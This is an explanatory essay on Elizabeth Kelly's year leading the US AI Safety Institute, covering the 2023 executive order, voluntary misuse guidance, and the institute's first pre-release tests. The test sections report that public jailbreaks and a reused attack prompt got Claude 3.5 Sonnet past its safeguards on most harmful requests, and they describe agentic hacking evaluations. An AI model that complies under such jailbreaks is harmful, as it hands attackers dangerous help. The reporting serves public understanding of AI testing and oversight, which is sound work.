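# Elizabeth Kelly, first director of the US AI Safety Institute

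## Kelly's career, the 2023 executive order and the new institute

Elizabeth Kelly is an American lawyer and policy official who led the US AI Safety Institute, a small federal body for testing advanced AI models, from February 2024 to February 2025. Before that she worked in the White House, where she helped draft President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. She now works for Anthropic, one of the AI companies whose models the institute agreed to test. Concordia's short online biography, *Elizabeth Kelly*, gives her title there as Head of Beneficial Deployments.

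Kelly's record matters because the institute was an experiment in overseeing AI without the legal power to compel companies. It could test an unreleased model only with the developer's permission, and following its published guidance was voluntary. Kelly believed companies would cooperate anyway, because safety would earn trust and so attract customers. Her year in office provides some of the best available evidence on whether she was right.

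### A career in economic policy

Kelly holds a bachelor's degree from Duke, a master's in comparative social policy from Oxford and a law degree from Yale, according to *Elizabeth Kelly* (2024), her official biography at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the institute. She had no technical training in AI. On the Barefoot Innovation Podcast (2024), a few weeks before her appointment, she said she started out in the Obama administration, working on retirement and consumer finance, including caps on loans to military service members. She then joined United Income, a financial technology start-up, as roughly its tenth employee and ran its operations. After Capital One bought the company, she became senior vice president of growth at the bank's investing arm.

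She returned to government through the Biden transition team and went on to the National Economic Council, the White House office that coordinates economic policy, where she covered financial regulation and the economic effects of technology, including AI. On the podcast she talked about AI much as a financial regulator would, partly because the host asked mostly about finance. She worried about lending models that discriminate, scammers who clone a relative's voice, and a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon that briefly moved the stock market. She also feared that training costs above $100 million would shut small firms out. Her remark about bias, "If we can't measure the bias, we can't manage it," also fits her next job.

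### What the executive order did

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023. It sets out eight principles, which cover safety, competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI and American leadership abroad. Most of the text assigns tasks to federal agencies. The law firm Akin Gump, in *President Biden Issues Long-Awaited Artificial Intelligence (AI) Executive Order*, counted directives to more than twenty agencies, with deadlines of between 30 and 365 days. The Labor Department, for instance, had to write best practices for employers who bring AI into the workplace.

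Two parts of section 4 matter most for Kelly's later work. The first gave NIST 270 days to produce guidance on safe AI development. NIST had to write a generative AI companion to its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, and another companion to its guide on secure software. It also had to start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, particularly in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and to write guidelines for red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its flaws.

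The second part was the order's main demand on the private sector. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government make demands of industry for national defence. It covered "dual-use foundation models", broadly trained models that have at least tens of billions of parameters and could seriously threaten security, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. A company developing such a model had to tell the government about its training plans, who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs), how the company protected them, and the results of its red-team tests.

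Nobody can know in advance which models will be dangerous, so the order used computing power as a proxy. Until the Commerce Department set better criteria, the reporting duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of computing clusters that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second also had to report. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would take about eleven and a half days to reach the main threshold.

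In July 2024 Kelly explained the rule in an interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. According to the CSIS transcript, *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), she said that most models then on the market were at around 10^25, so the rule was meant for the next generation. She also made clear that the rule was run by the Bureau of Industry and Security, another part of the Commerce Department, which had still not finalised the details nine months after the order. The institute worked closely with the bureau but did not share its legal authority. Kelly did not want the institute to tie itself to the 10^26 threshold, because smaller and cheaper models kept improving and she thought a model's capabilities mattered more than its size.

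President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on 20 January 2025, according to a note to the US Code in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*.

### How much of it was Kelly's

NIST gives the most specific account of Kelly's role in the order, calling her "a driving force behind the domestic components", which it lists as promoting competition, protecting privacy, and supporting workers and consumers. It adds that she helped lead the administration's dealings with allies on AI. The wording comes almost unchanged from the press release on her appointment. TIME quoted that release in February 2024, along with an unnamed official who said Kelly had worked on the order from the beginning. In September, TIME's *Elizabeth Kelly* (2024), a profile for the magazine's list of influential people in AI, gave her broader credit, calling her "one of the lead drafters" of the order without mentioning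 domestic components.

Other accounts credit more people with shaping the order. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Reich (2025), a Stanford political philosopher who worked under Kelly at the institute, named Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser on AI, as one of the order's chief architects. Rob Reich's account is second-hand, since he joined the government only after the order was out. Buchanan advised Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff. Reed told Fortune (2023) that President Biden's part involved months of meetings, fake AI images of himself and his dog, and a final review in the Oval Office that ran to 70 minutes instead of 30. An aide to former President Obama told ABC News that Obama had also sounded out company leaders, advocates and academics to inform the administration's approach.

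In September 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the president of RAND, a research organisation that does a great deal of work for the government, to demand an account of its role in the order. Cruz (2024) cited reporting by Politico that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4. His letter is partisan, and in much of it he argues that the order was a cover for censorship. But he also acknowledges that a RAND spokesperson had described the contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. By either account, people outside the government contributed ideas to the order before Biden signed it.

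The description of Kelly as "lead drafter" is believable for the sections on competition, privacy, workers and consumers, which an economic adviser would naturally draft. It is much less believable for section 4, which gave the institute most of its work. Other people seem to have done more than Kelly to design the safety testing programme she took over.

### Setting up the institute

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute in November 2023 at the US embassy in London, while visiting for the first global AI Safety Summit. Britain announced its own institute a day later, TIME reported. Earlier that year, the White House had persuaded leading AI companies to agree voluntarily to let outsiders test their newest models before release. According to Reich, the American institute's main purpose was to design and run those tests, chiefly for risks to national security such as biological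 weapons and cyberattacks.

The administration put the institute inside NIST, a Commerce Department agency founded in 1901. NIST is a scientific agency that works on measurement and technical standards and does not regulate. Its researchers have won Nobel Prizes. VentureBeat, reporting on Kelly's appointment, said NIST had about 3,400 staff and a yearly budget of just over $1.6 billion. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI testing nonprofit Humane Intelligence, told VentureBeat that she loved the choice of NIST. She pointed out that its people are career civil servants and so less exposed to "the whims of whoever is in power".

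Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Kelly director on 7 February 2024. Elham Tabassi, a senior NIST official in information technology, became chief technology officer the same day. According to the press release, Kelly would provide executive leadership and management, and Tabassi would lead the technical programmes.

Five more people joined the leadership in April. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named Paul Christiano head of AI safety, responsible for designing and conducting tests of frontier models, the most capable of their day. Christiano had led a research team at OpenAI and done pioneering work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He had also started one of the first groups to test other companies' models independently.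 Adam Russell became chief vision officer and Mara Campbell became acting chief operating officer. Mark Latonero took charge of international work, and Reich took charge of relations with civil society.

In judging Kelly, it matters that Christiano and, above him, Tabassi were responsible for the design of the tests. Kelly was responsible for the organisation as a whole, including its place among the other agencies and making its case to the public. When the CSIS interviewer, Gregory Allen, recalled wondering who in the US government was qualified to test these models, she pointed to Christiano and the people the institute was hiring from leading safety labs rather than to herself.

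### Money, buildings and members

Congress never passed a law to set up the institute, and money was short from the start. In January 2024 a group of senators from both parties asked for $10 million to establish it. When VentureBeat looked into the request a few weeks later, nobody could say where it stood, and Chowdhury called the institute an "unfunded mandate". Kelly later told TIME that senators from both parties had said to her, "we gave you 10 million, but it should have been 100 million". Reich recalls that Congress never funded the institute at all, and that the Commerce Department paid for it out of "couch change" left in its budget. The two accounts do not fully agree, but both describe a very small operation. Ten million dollars is well under one percent of NIST's budget, and less than the $15 million that Anthropic, Kelly's future employer, had urged Congress to give NIST for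 AI measurement in April 2023, before the institute existed.

Reich's hiring shows how the institute managed with little money. Stanford lent him to the government and kept paying his salary, and he considered it one of his main qualifications that he cost taxpayers nothing.

Allen put the British institute's budget at £50 million a year, about $65 million, and said it already had dozens of technical staff. His figure was more than six times what the senators had requested for Kelly's institute. Chowdhury had put the British budget at $100 million in total, or $10 million a year. That was no more per year than the senators' request, but it would let the British plan for a decade.

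NIST's buildings were also in poor condition. A National Academies study found that about 63% of its research facilities fell short of federal standards for building condition, according to Federal News Network's *Leaky roofs, power outages are symptoms of deferred maintenance at NIST*. The study backed a plan to more than triple the agency's construction and maintenance budget, Thomas (2023) reported in *Study sounds alarm on decaying NIST facilities*. The study's pictures showed corroded pipes and a leaking ceiling, and in March 2024 the Washington Post also reported mould and pests. It is hard to tell how far this held back the institute. Testing an AI model depends far more on computers and skilled people than on a good laboratory building, but a decaying campus cannot have helped with recruiting researchers who could earn many times the salary elsewhere.

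The institute tried to make up for its shortage of staff through a consortium of some 280 companies, universities and civil society groups, including developers of frontier models. Kelly told CSIS that the consortium had just launched task forces on questions such as biosecurity and safeguards, and that she wanted members to help improve both the tests and the guidance. At the $1,000 annual fee that VentureBeat reported, even 280 paying members would bring in only $280,000 a year, so the consortium was a source of expertise rather than funding. An earlier plan to draw on outside research had met criticism in December 2023, when members of the House Science Committee from both parties objected that NIST was planning research grants connected with the institute without announcing a competition. They singled out a proposed partnership with RAND.

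In September 2024, TIME asked Kelly whether she had what she needed, given the reports of mould, leaks and pests. She replied that the institute "absolutely" had the money and people for the tasks the executive order gave it, though she acknowledged that Congress could do more. Her answer should be treated with some caution, because a serving director has good reasons not to tell a magazine that her agency is underfunded. It also covers only the order's tasks, not whether the money was enough for the size of the risk.

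She had a case on that narrow measure. The 270-day deadline fell on 26 July 2024. That day, NIST released its final guidance on generative AI and on secure software, as well as the institute's first draft guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models. Kelly told CSIS the following week that the government had not missed a single deadline in the order. Testing frontier models, however, requires scarcer staff than writing guidance does, and it requires the companies' consent. At the end of July the institute had not yet begun to test models before their release, though Kelly expected to start in the months ahead.

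## Kelly's case for voluntary safety work, and the objections

Throughout 2024, Kelly repeatedly argued that safety leads to trust, trust to adoption, and adoption to innovation. She made this argument to CSIS in July, the Washington AI Network (2024) in August, TIME in September and an audience of business leaders in November. It was her answer to people who think safety work slows AI down. When Allen, the CSIS interviewer, brought up the open letter that had called for a pause in AI research, she said the Commerce Department did not see safety and innovation as at odds. If she was right, a government body would not need the power to compel anyone, because companies that want customers would want their models tested.

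### From safety to innovation

Kelly argued that companies gain from safety because customers buy more of a product they trust, and because the industry avoids an accident that could set everyone back. Allen compared this to electric cars, saying few people would buy one that had a 10 percent chance of bursting into flames. He also asked why the government needs its own testers if companies already have a reason to be safe. Kelly replied that the stakes were high, the models were improving fast, and the government knew things about weapons and cyberattacks that companies did not. She added that laboratories, research institutes and nonprofits were all producing different standards, so somebody had to set a "gold standard".

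Safety only produces trust if customers can tell a safe model from an unsafe one, and hardly any customer can check whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. This is a good argument for an outside tester, but the tester has to be willing to report bad results, and Kelly was wary of that role. When Tammy Haddad, who hosted the August interview, suggested that Kelly was both the industry's partner and its watchdog, Kelly said "I wouldn't quite put it that way" and talked about a shared interest in safe systems. Companies may be more willing to let a tester who talks like this examine their models, but a sceptical customer will give less weight to the tester's approval.

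The evidence that trust drives adoption is mixed. Kelly described ChatGPT as the fastest-growing consumer product of all time, and it reached that point before her institute existed, so consumers did not wait for a government test. Businesses are more careful. At the November event, recorded in Fortune's *Can AI be governed?*, a questioner from Eurofins, a company that operates in 62 countries, said it wanted to use AI but worried about intellectual property and its clients' confidentiality. This supports Kelly's view that distrust holds companies back, but it also shows that the distrust can be about matters that tests for biological and cyber risks would not settle.

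Kelly said least about how adoption leads to innovation. She usually listed the benefits she hoped for, such as new drugs, individualised education and carbon capture. That link is plausible, since sales pay for research. But sales also pay for more capable models, which bring the new risks that the institute was trying to keep up with.

Her point about accidents has a bigger weakness. A company that releases a dangerous model keeps the revenue, while its competitors and the public share in the harm from any disaster. The industry as a whole can therefore have a strong interest in safety while each company has a weaker one, especially if it is racing the others.

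Kelly's argument for government expertise was stronger, because commercial incentives can't give a company access to classified knowledge. She named the defence and intelligence agencies as sources of expertise on cyber risks, and the departments of Homeland Security, Health and Energy on biological ones. The institute's own draft guidance, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), says that information about chemical and biological weapons can be closely guarded, and that AI developers may not employ anyone qualified to assess the danger.

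She also defended the unusual decision to put research, testing and guidance in one body. Allen said he would have expected the National Science Foundation to do the research and something like the road safety agency to do the testing. Kelly answered that nobody yet understood these models well enough to separate the jobs. Testers find problems, researchers look for the causes, and the guidance has to change as they learn. She said government typically issues guidance and considers the job finished, which would not work for AI. Her argument is a good one for a young science, but the institute needs companies' permission to test their models, which gives it a reason not to annoy them when it writes advice on how they should behave.

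### What she meant by AI safety

Researchers and campaigners have long argued about whether AI safety should mean preventing future catastrophes or dealing with harm that AI already does. Kelly included both, telling TIME that she took "a really broad view" that covered national security, privacy and synthetic content (images, audio and video that AI generates). In August she added bias and discrimination. She said child sexual abuse material and sexual images of real people made without their consent were among the risks that are "existential for people on a daily basis".

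The institute's guidance was narrower than that. Its July 2024 draft covers abuse images, weapons and cyberattacks, but expressly leaves out bias, discrimination and hallucination (the tendency of models to state falsehoods as fact), which other NIST guidance covered.

Kelly preferred to judge models by capability rather than computing power, citing Anthropic's Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The same preference appears in the draft, which treats data, computing power and model size as useful rough guides but says it is uncertain how they relate to any particular risk.

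This view suits a voluntary body better than a regulator. A company can calculate how much computing power it will use before training starts, so a law can impose duties based on that amount in advance, but capabilities can't be measured until there is a model to test. The draft's partial solution is for developers to forecast a new model's capabilities from those of similar existing models, and to test more often during development when the forecast is uncertain.

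### The misuse guidance

The guidance is the best example of how Kelly hoped to influence companies without legal force. Its seven objectives cover the stages of a model's life. A developer should anticipate misuse, plan for it, prevent theft of the model, measure the risk, manage that risk before release, respond to misuse afterwards, and be open about all of this. Kelly counted 21 practices under these objectives.

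A developer assessing the risk that its model could help someone build a biological weapon starts before training, by writing a "threat profile" that sets out who the attacker might be, what they would try to do and which of the model's abilities would help. It also decides how much risk would be unacceptable. Once it has a model, it runs quick automated tests, then slower and more precise ones if the results are worrying or unclear. It then gives an independent red team at least as much information as a real attacker would have, and sees whether the team can get past the safeguards. It releases the model only if the remaining risk is within the limit it set.

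Each practice comes with a list of documents the developer could share, such as its threat profiles, the red team's results and its reasons for going ahead with a release. These documents could give the guidance influence. Allen suggested to Kelly that a bank's chief technology officer might read the guidance and then ask Google or Microsoft, "are you doing this?" Kelly, who had just made the same point about the US government as a possible buyer, answered "Exactly". In August she said the guidance went further on public transparency than most of the major companies did.

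The bank is a weaker example than it seems. A bank with a customer chatbot will mostly worry about wrong answers and unfair treatment, and the guidance covers neither. The guidance does cover biological weapons, but a bank is hardly more exposed to those than anyone else, so it has little reason to pay extra for a supplier that guards against them. The bank's choice of supplier also has no effect on which model attackers use for cyberattacks against it. Market pressure of this kind works best when the buyer suffers the harm, but the institute was most concerned about harm to other people.

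### The second draft, and no final version

Kelly told CSIS that the institute would finalise the guidance "later this year", and repeated the promise in August. Instead it released a second draft on 15 January 2025, five days before the change of administration. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, more than 70 experts had commented on the first draft. The institute added long appendices on chemical and biological risk, cyber risk and evaluation methods, as well as advice for cloud providers, app stores and others in the supply chain. It adapted the text for developers of open models, which anyone can download, and put more weight on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds beyond what criminals can already do with existing tools.

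The January version is also softer in tone than the July draft. The opening sentence of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) now describes the guidelines as "voluntary". One practice in the July draft was for companies to identify a level of misuse risk they considered unacceptable. In January the institute replaced it with matching a model's expected capabilities to suitable protections, and mentioned risk tolerance only as something to consider. The institute also stopped telling developers to rely on outside red teams with real independence from the company, and instead listed independence as one factor among several in choosing a team.

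The January draft still advises a company to adjust or halt development if it cannot adequately manage the risk of someone stealing a dangerous model, and it is much more useful to an engineer than the first draft. But it no longer recommends that a company write down its own limit in advance, which is one of the few things an outsider can hold a company to.

Groups on different sides welcomed the result. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research institutions that promotes open AI, said NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that wanted stronger oversight, praised the draft's "structured and pragmatic guidance" and said several changes matched its earlier requests.

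Comments closed on 15 March 2025, and no final version has followed. As of December 2026, the second draft is still the latest entry for this guidance on NIST's news list for the institute's successor. The successor has moved on to other documents, including a draft on automated benchmark tests and another, open for comment until February 2027, on measuring how much AI helps people attempting a task. NIST has worked faster before, finalizing three other publications in July 2024 about three months after their drafts.

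### "We don't actually know which ones work"

At the Reuters NEXT conference in New York on 10 December 2024, Kelly said it was difficult for policymakers to recommend safeguards when "we don't actually know which ones work and which ones don't" (Dastin, Li and Hu, 2024, *AI safety is hard to steer with science in flux*). She said that jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards, could be easy. Tampering with the digital watermarks that identify an image as AI-generated could also be easy, she said, so the authorities could not yet give industry guidance on watermarking.

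This was consistent with the institute's earlier statements. The July draft had already described methods for evaluating safeguards as "nascent", and in January the institute added that the safeguards themselves were "often brittle". Still, it was striking for the head of a safety institute to say this in public, and it can be used to support both Kelly's case and the objections to it.

It helps the case for a body that does research as well as testing, and it helps her case against fixed rules. If Congress had written the best-known safeguard of 2023 into law, companies might have had to keep using it after everyone knew how to get around it.

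This admission weakens the rest of her argument. If nobody knows which safeguards work, the institute cannot give a bank much reason to trust one supplier over another, and her argument that safety leads to innovation fails at its first step. Under the guidance, developers should also have evidence that a safeguard works before they rely on it. Following that advice would mean holding back a dangerous model until the evidence exists, but a voluntary body cannot make a company wait. A law could require companies to submit to testing and publish the results without naming particular safeguards, which would produce the knowledge that Kelly said was missing. On balance, her admission supports the institute's research far better than it supports leaving companies free to refuse.

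### The case for binding rules

The Center for AI Policy made this case after the institute published its test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in which publicly available jailbreaks usually got past the model's safeguards. The center wrote that in any other industry, the discovery that an important product was "failing key safety tests would lead to a recall". It called for more oversight of frontier models and said that Congress should at least formally authorise the institute. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that lobbies on technology policy, took a milder position when the Commerce Department renamed the institute in June 2025, saying that lawmakers had to make sure it had "sufficient resources and authority".

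Carme Artigas, a lead negotiator of the European Union's AI Act and co-chair of a United Nations advisory body on AI, put the argument to Kelly directly at the November event. She said ethical guidelines are "nice to have" but give nobody rights. She wanted "some external auditing in very particular use cases, especially the high-risk ones". She cited the drug industry as highly regulated, competitive and very profitable, and said she would never take a pill that the Food and Drug Administration had not approved. She agreed with Kelly that people will not adopt what they do not trust. She thought law was a good way to create that trust, though she accepted that other countries might manage with voluntary commitments.

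The drug comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks regulation must kill an industry, but it is less helpful as a model for testing, because drug regulators have established trial methods and AI testers do not. The recall comparison has a similar problem. The institute noted that other AI systems had the same weakness, so a strict pass mark would have taken most leading models off the market. Some supporters of regulation would accept that, but it is a much bigger demand than the word "recall" suggests.

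Kelly's own comparisons tend to support her opponents' case. She told CSIS that American airplane safety requirements, which other countries had adopted, showed how leading on safety could fuel innovation, but then had to add that hers were "not requirements". At the Fortune event, she said more legislation was needed in other areas, such as privacy. But when the moderator asked whether regulation and innovation were in tension, she answered about safety instead, saying it should not be in tension with innovation.

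### The case against government safety work

Before his re-election, Donald Trump said he would repeal the 2023 executive order because, in the moderator's paraphrase, it hindered innovation. Kelly replied that several parts of the order promoted innovation, through research money, foreign talent and access to data and chips, and that the institute's work was "distinct" from the order. In August she had described the institute as "very much a creature of" the order. The August description was more accurate, and it explains why opponents of the order were suspicious of the institute.

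Industry's complaints were more specific. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) said the first draft of the misuse guidance treated very different models alike. It wanted the institute to label a practice "aspirational" wherever no technical guidance existed for carrying it out. That criticism is fair, because the institute was telling companies to measure things nobody yet knew how to measure well.

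Voluntary guidance still burdens developers if it has influence. Kelly hoped that customers would demand compliance, so she could not really argue that the guidance would burden no one. If every large buyer asks for the paperwork, suppliers have to produce it whether or not the law requires it, and small developers will find that hardest.

The other fear is political control. The misuse guidance lends little support to Senator Cruz's charge of censorship, since it deals mainly with weapons, hacking and sexual abuse images. But Kelly's broad definition of safety brought the institute closer to political speech. She told CSIS that misuse included depicting "events that never occurred". At the August event, a BBC journalist mentioned a dispute over whether pictures of a rally in Detroit were real, and asked what guidance the institute had for politics. Kelly said she could not discuss candidates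 or campaigns and talked about detection methods instead. Her answer was proper, but a government body that advises on which images are authentic will keep getting such questions.

By late 2026 there was a better example of political control than anything Cruz had found. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the Trump administration planned to move three senior officials from the institute's successor to the White House. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) described a tiny division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. People who fear government influence over AI and people who want stronger testing both have reason to object, because companies and the public can no longer see what the testers find.

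### Two questions that divide the sides

Much of this disagreement depends on facts that nobody knew when Kelly took the job, such as whether testers who need a company's permission can be a useful check on it. They would need early enough access, and enough freedom to publish, for their findings to affect what the company releases.

The other question is whether a body like this can outlast a change of government. Kelly wanted Congress to authorise the institute so that it would be "a lasting enduring institution", and in August 2024 she was pleased that a bill by Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell had just passed committee. A Politico reporter asked her how the government's information about powerful models would survive a new president. She answered, in part, that the government should not be the only one to have it. If companies published enough about their tests, outside researchers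 could keep checking them whoever was in office. That depends on companies choosing to publish, and the guidance encouraging this is still a draft.

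## The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and what the first tests showed

On 29 August 2024 the institute announced that it had signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each set up a framework for the institute to receive the company's major new models before and after their public release. The institute and each company would also jointly research how to measure models' abilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart, UK AISI, in suggesting safety improvements to both companies.

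Kelly called the agreements "just the start". She had spoken of commitments from all the leading developers, but at first only OpenAI and Anthropic signed. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, more than a year after she left.

The full texts of the agreements are not public. The announcement does not specify how many days testers would have with a model or what would happen if they found something alarming. It also mentions no power to delay a release. The institute probably had none, since it lacked legal authority and would have had good reason to announce a veto if the companies had granted one.

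### The first test: Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The first model tested was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024. The American and British institutes ran separate tests, gave Anthropic their findings before the release, and published the results on 19 November. They also tested three existing models, the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, on the same questions, though they did not run every test on every model. The comparison gives a rough idea of how much risk the new model adds to that of existing ones.

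To test hacking skills, the American institute used 40 public challenges from four professional-level competitions. Each challenge requires the contestant to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. The model worked as an agent: software ran its commands on a virtual computer, returned the output and prompted it for the next step. The model had ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt, and one success counted as solving the challenge.

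NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that upgraded Sonnet solved 32.5% of the challenges and the best reference model solved 35%. That is 13 out of 40 against 14. In the full technical report, US AISI and UK AISI described the difference as smaller than measurement error. UK AISI also had its own set of 47 challenges, some of which it rated at the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years' professional experience. Upgraded Sonnet solved 36% of the apprentice-level challenges and the best reference model solved 29%.

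Another set of tasks measured how well the model could do AI research. The agent received a weak machine-learning model, such as one for identifying sea creatures in underwater photographs, and had to improve it. A score of 0% meant no improvement and 100% meant matching the best human result. Upgraded Sonnet averaged 57%, against 48% for the best reference model (46% in the technical report's own table). However, the institutes found no statistically significant improvement over the older Sonnet.

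On multiple-choice biology research questions, the upgraded Sonnet scored about as well as the reference models and mostly well below human experts. When the testers gave it bioinformatics software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Testing the model without the software would have missed this, which is a good reason to test models with the tools a real user would have. The British institute chose not to publish its biology findings.

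The clearest result was that the model's safeguards could be bypassed. The American testers used jailbreaks that were already public and, in most cases, got the model to answer requests it should have refused. The British testers reused an attack prompt they had written for the older Sonnet, without changing it. On one public set of harmful requests, the new model complied with about 78% on the first try and 98% within five tries, while the older model had complied with almost 99% on the first try. The new model's lower first-try rate might mean Anthropic had improved its defences, or only that an attack works best on the model it was designed for.

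The institutes fairly added that a company can have protections against misuse besides the ones they tested. Still, the results gave good reason to doubt that a leading company's safeguards would stop a determined attacker.

### The second test: OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, and the institutes published their results on 18 December. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped the American institute with the cyber tests, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. The cyber experts read records of the models' attempts and gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were. Kelly had promised companies this access to government knowledge.

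On the same 40 hacking challenges, o1 solved 18 (45%), while the best reference model solved 14. Those 18 included everything the reference models solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them did. The individual results in US AISI and UK AISI (2024) make this finding look a little less solid. Of the three cryptography challenges, o1 solved one in all ten attempts, another in three and the last in only one, but all three count equally towards the 18.

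A gap of four challenges is more interesting than a gap of one, especially since o1 solved every challenge that the other models solved. But four is still a small number, and the improvement was mostly in one kind of puzzle. In the same table, no model solved a challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes, which gives a rough idea of the models' limits at the time.

On other tests, o1's results were unremarkable or worse. It scored 48% on the machine-learning tasks, against 49% for the best reference model, and 50% on the British software engineering tasks, against 67% for upgraded Sonnet. The early version that the testers received had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, so they adjusted their agents to help it recover from errors. In one British test that required working with faulty tools, o1 succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 73% for its predecessor,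 o1-preview. The institutes warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher on many of the tests.

That version also lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public release, and the institutes published no safeguard results for o1. After the Sonnet findings, many readers would most have wanted to see those results.

### Why Sonnet scored 57% in November and 49% in December

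A careful reader of the two reports will notice something odd. In November, upgraded Sonnet averaged 57% on the machine-learning tasks. In December it was one of the reference models, yet the best score among them was 49%. The model had not changed, but its scores had:

| Tests of upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | November 2024 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| American cyber challenges | 13 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
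| British cyber tasks, apprentice level | 36% | 46% |
| American machine-learning tasks | 57% | 49% |
| British software engineering tasks | 66% | 67% |

The technical reports show several changes to the machine-learning test. In November the model had five attempts at each task, with 60 messages per attempt and a limit of ten hours, though most attempts finished within four. In December it had ten attempts with 100 messages each, but only two hours of running time for its tools. The November agents were also tuned for the two Sonnet models, while the December agents included changes made for o1.

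The December table omits house-price prediction, one of the nine tasks, but that does not explain the fall. On the eight tasks in both tables, upgraded Sonnet's average fell from 58% to 49%, and the older Sonnet's from 44% to 30%. The most likely causes are the shorter running time, since training a model is slow, and the absence of agents designed around Sonnet. Chance may also have contributed, since the standard error on each of upgraded Sonnet's averages was six or seven points. The institutes changed several test conditions at once, so the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

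Scores from different reports therefore should not go on the same chart. Under the same conditions, o1 and Sonnet did equally well at AI research, but their headline scores of 48% and 57% make o1 look much weaker. Sonnet's cyber score also rose by one challenge between reports, as much as the gap between it and the best reference model in November.

In the December report, o1 ranked slightly behind o1-preview and upgraded Sonnet on the average of all ten attempts, but first when only the best attempt at each task counted, with 81% against o1-preview's 78%. The second measure better reflects the situation of most attackers, who can keep trying and use whatever works.

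The testers published enough detail for outsiders to find these problems, which is more than many companies do, and the problems don't mean their work was poor. But a government needs a fixed test, repeated in the same way, to measure how fast AI is becoming dangerous, and the institute did not yet have one.

### What such tests can tell a government

The tests gave the government first-hand knowledge of new models before their public release, which was useful even without any power over the companies. If o1 had solved 35 of the 40 challenges instead of 18, NSA officials would have known before its release and could have begun warning the people who defend important networks.

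The institutes' scores are closer to a minimum than to a measure of what the models could do, so a low score is much less informative than a high one. The institutes tried only a few ways of setting up their agents and spent far less than it would have cost to pay a person to do the same tasks. They also expected users to find better techniques after release.

Actual danger is also hard to judge from test scores. Competition puzzles are only a rough stand-in for attacks on real networks. In biology, the American institute said it remained uncertain how o1's abilities would translate into real-world risks. It thought better evidence would come from studies in which people attempt laboratory work with an AI's help, but such studies are very hard to fit into a short period before a launch. In both technical reports, the institutes told readers not to take the results as a sign that a model was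 "safe or appropriate for release".

Short access therefore limited what the testers could learn, and because the results were published after release, others could do less about them. Anthropic had the safeguard findings before it released the model on 22 October. A bank that adopted the model that day would have had to wait four weeks to learn that public jailbreaks usually worked on it. This is a problem for Kelly's argument that safety creates trust and trust sells products, because customers need the information before they buy.

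Anthropic had a reasonable case for releasing the model, because competing models had the same weakness and holding this one back would have protected few people. The company may also have fixed other problems the testers reported, but neither of NIST's summaries mentions a change that a company made because of the tests. On this evidence, the agreements gave the government useful information but were a weak check on the companies.

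### More companies, fewer published results

Testing continued under the Trump administration, which renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation that found serious security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and in May 2026 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's models are open, so CAISI did not need an agreement to test them. It could also criticise them without risking its access to American models.

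On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards, which lets testers measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. The agreements allowed testing in classified settings. CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the new administration's priorities. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* identified these as the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

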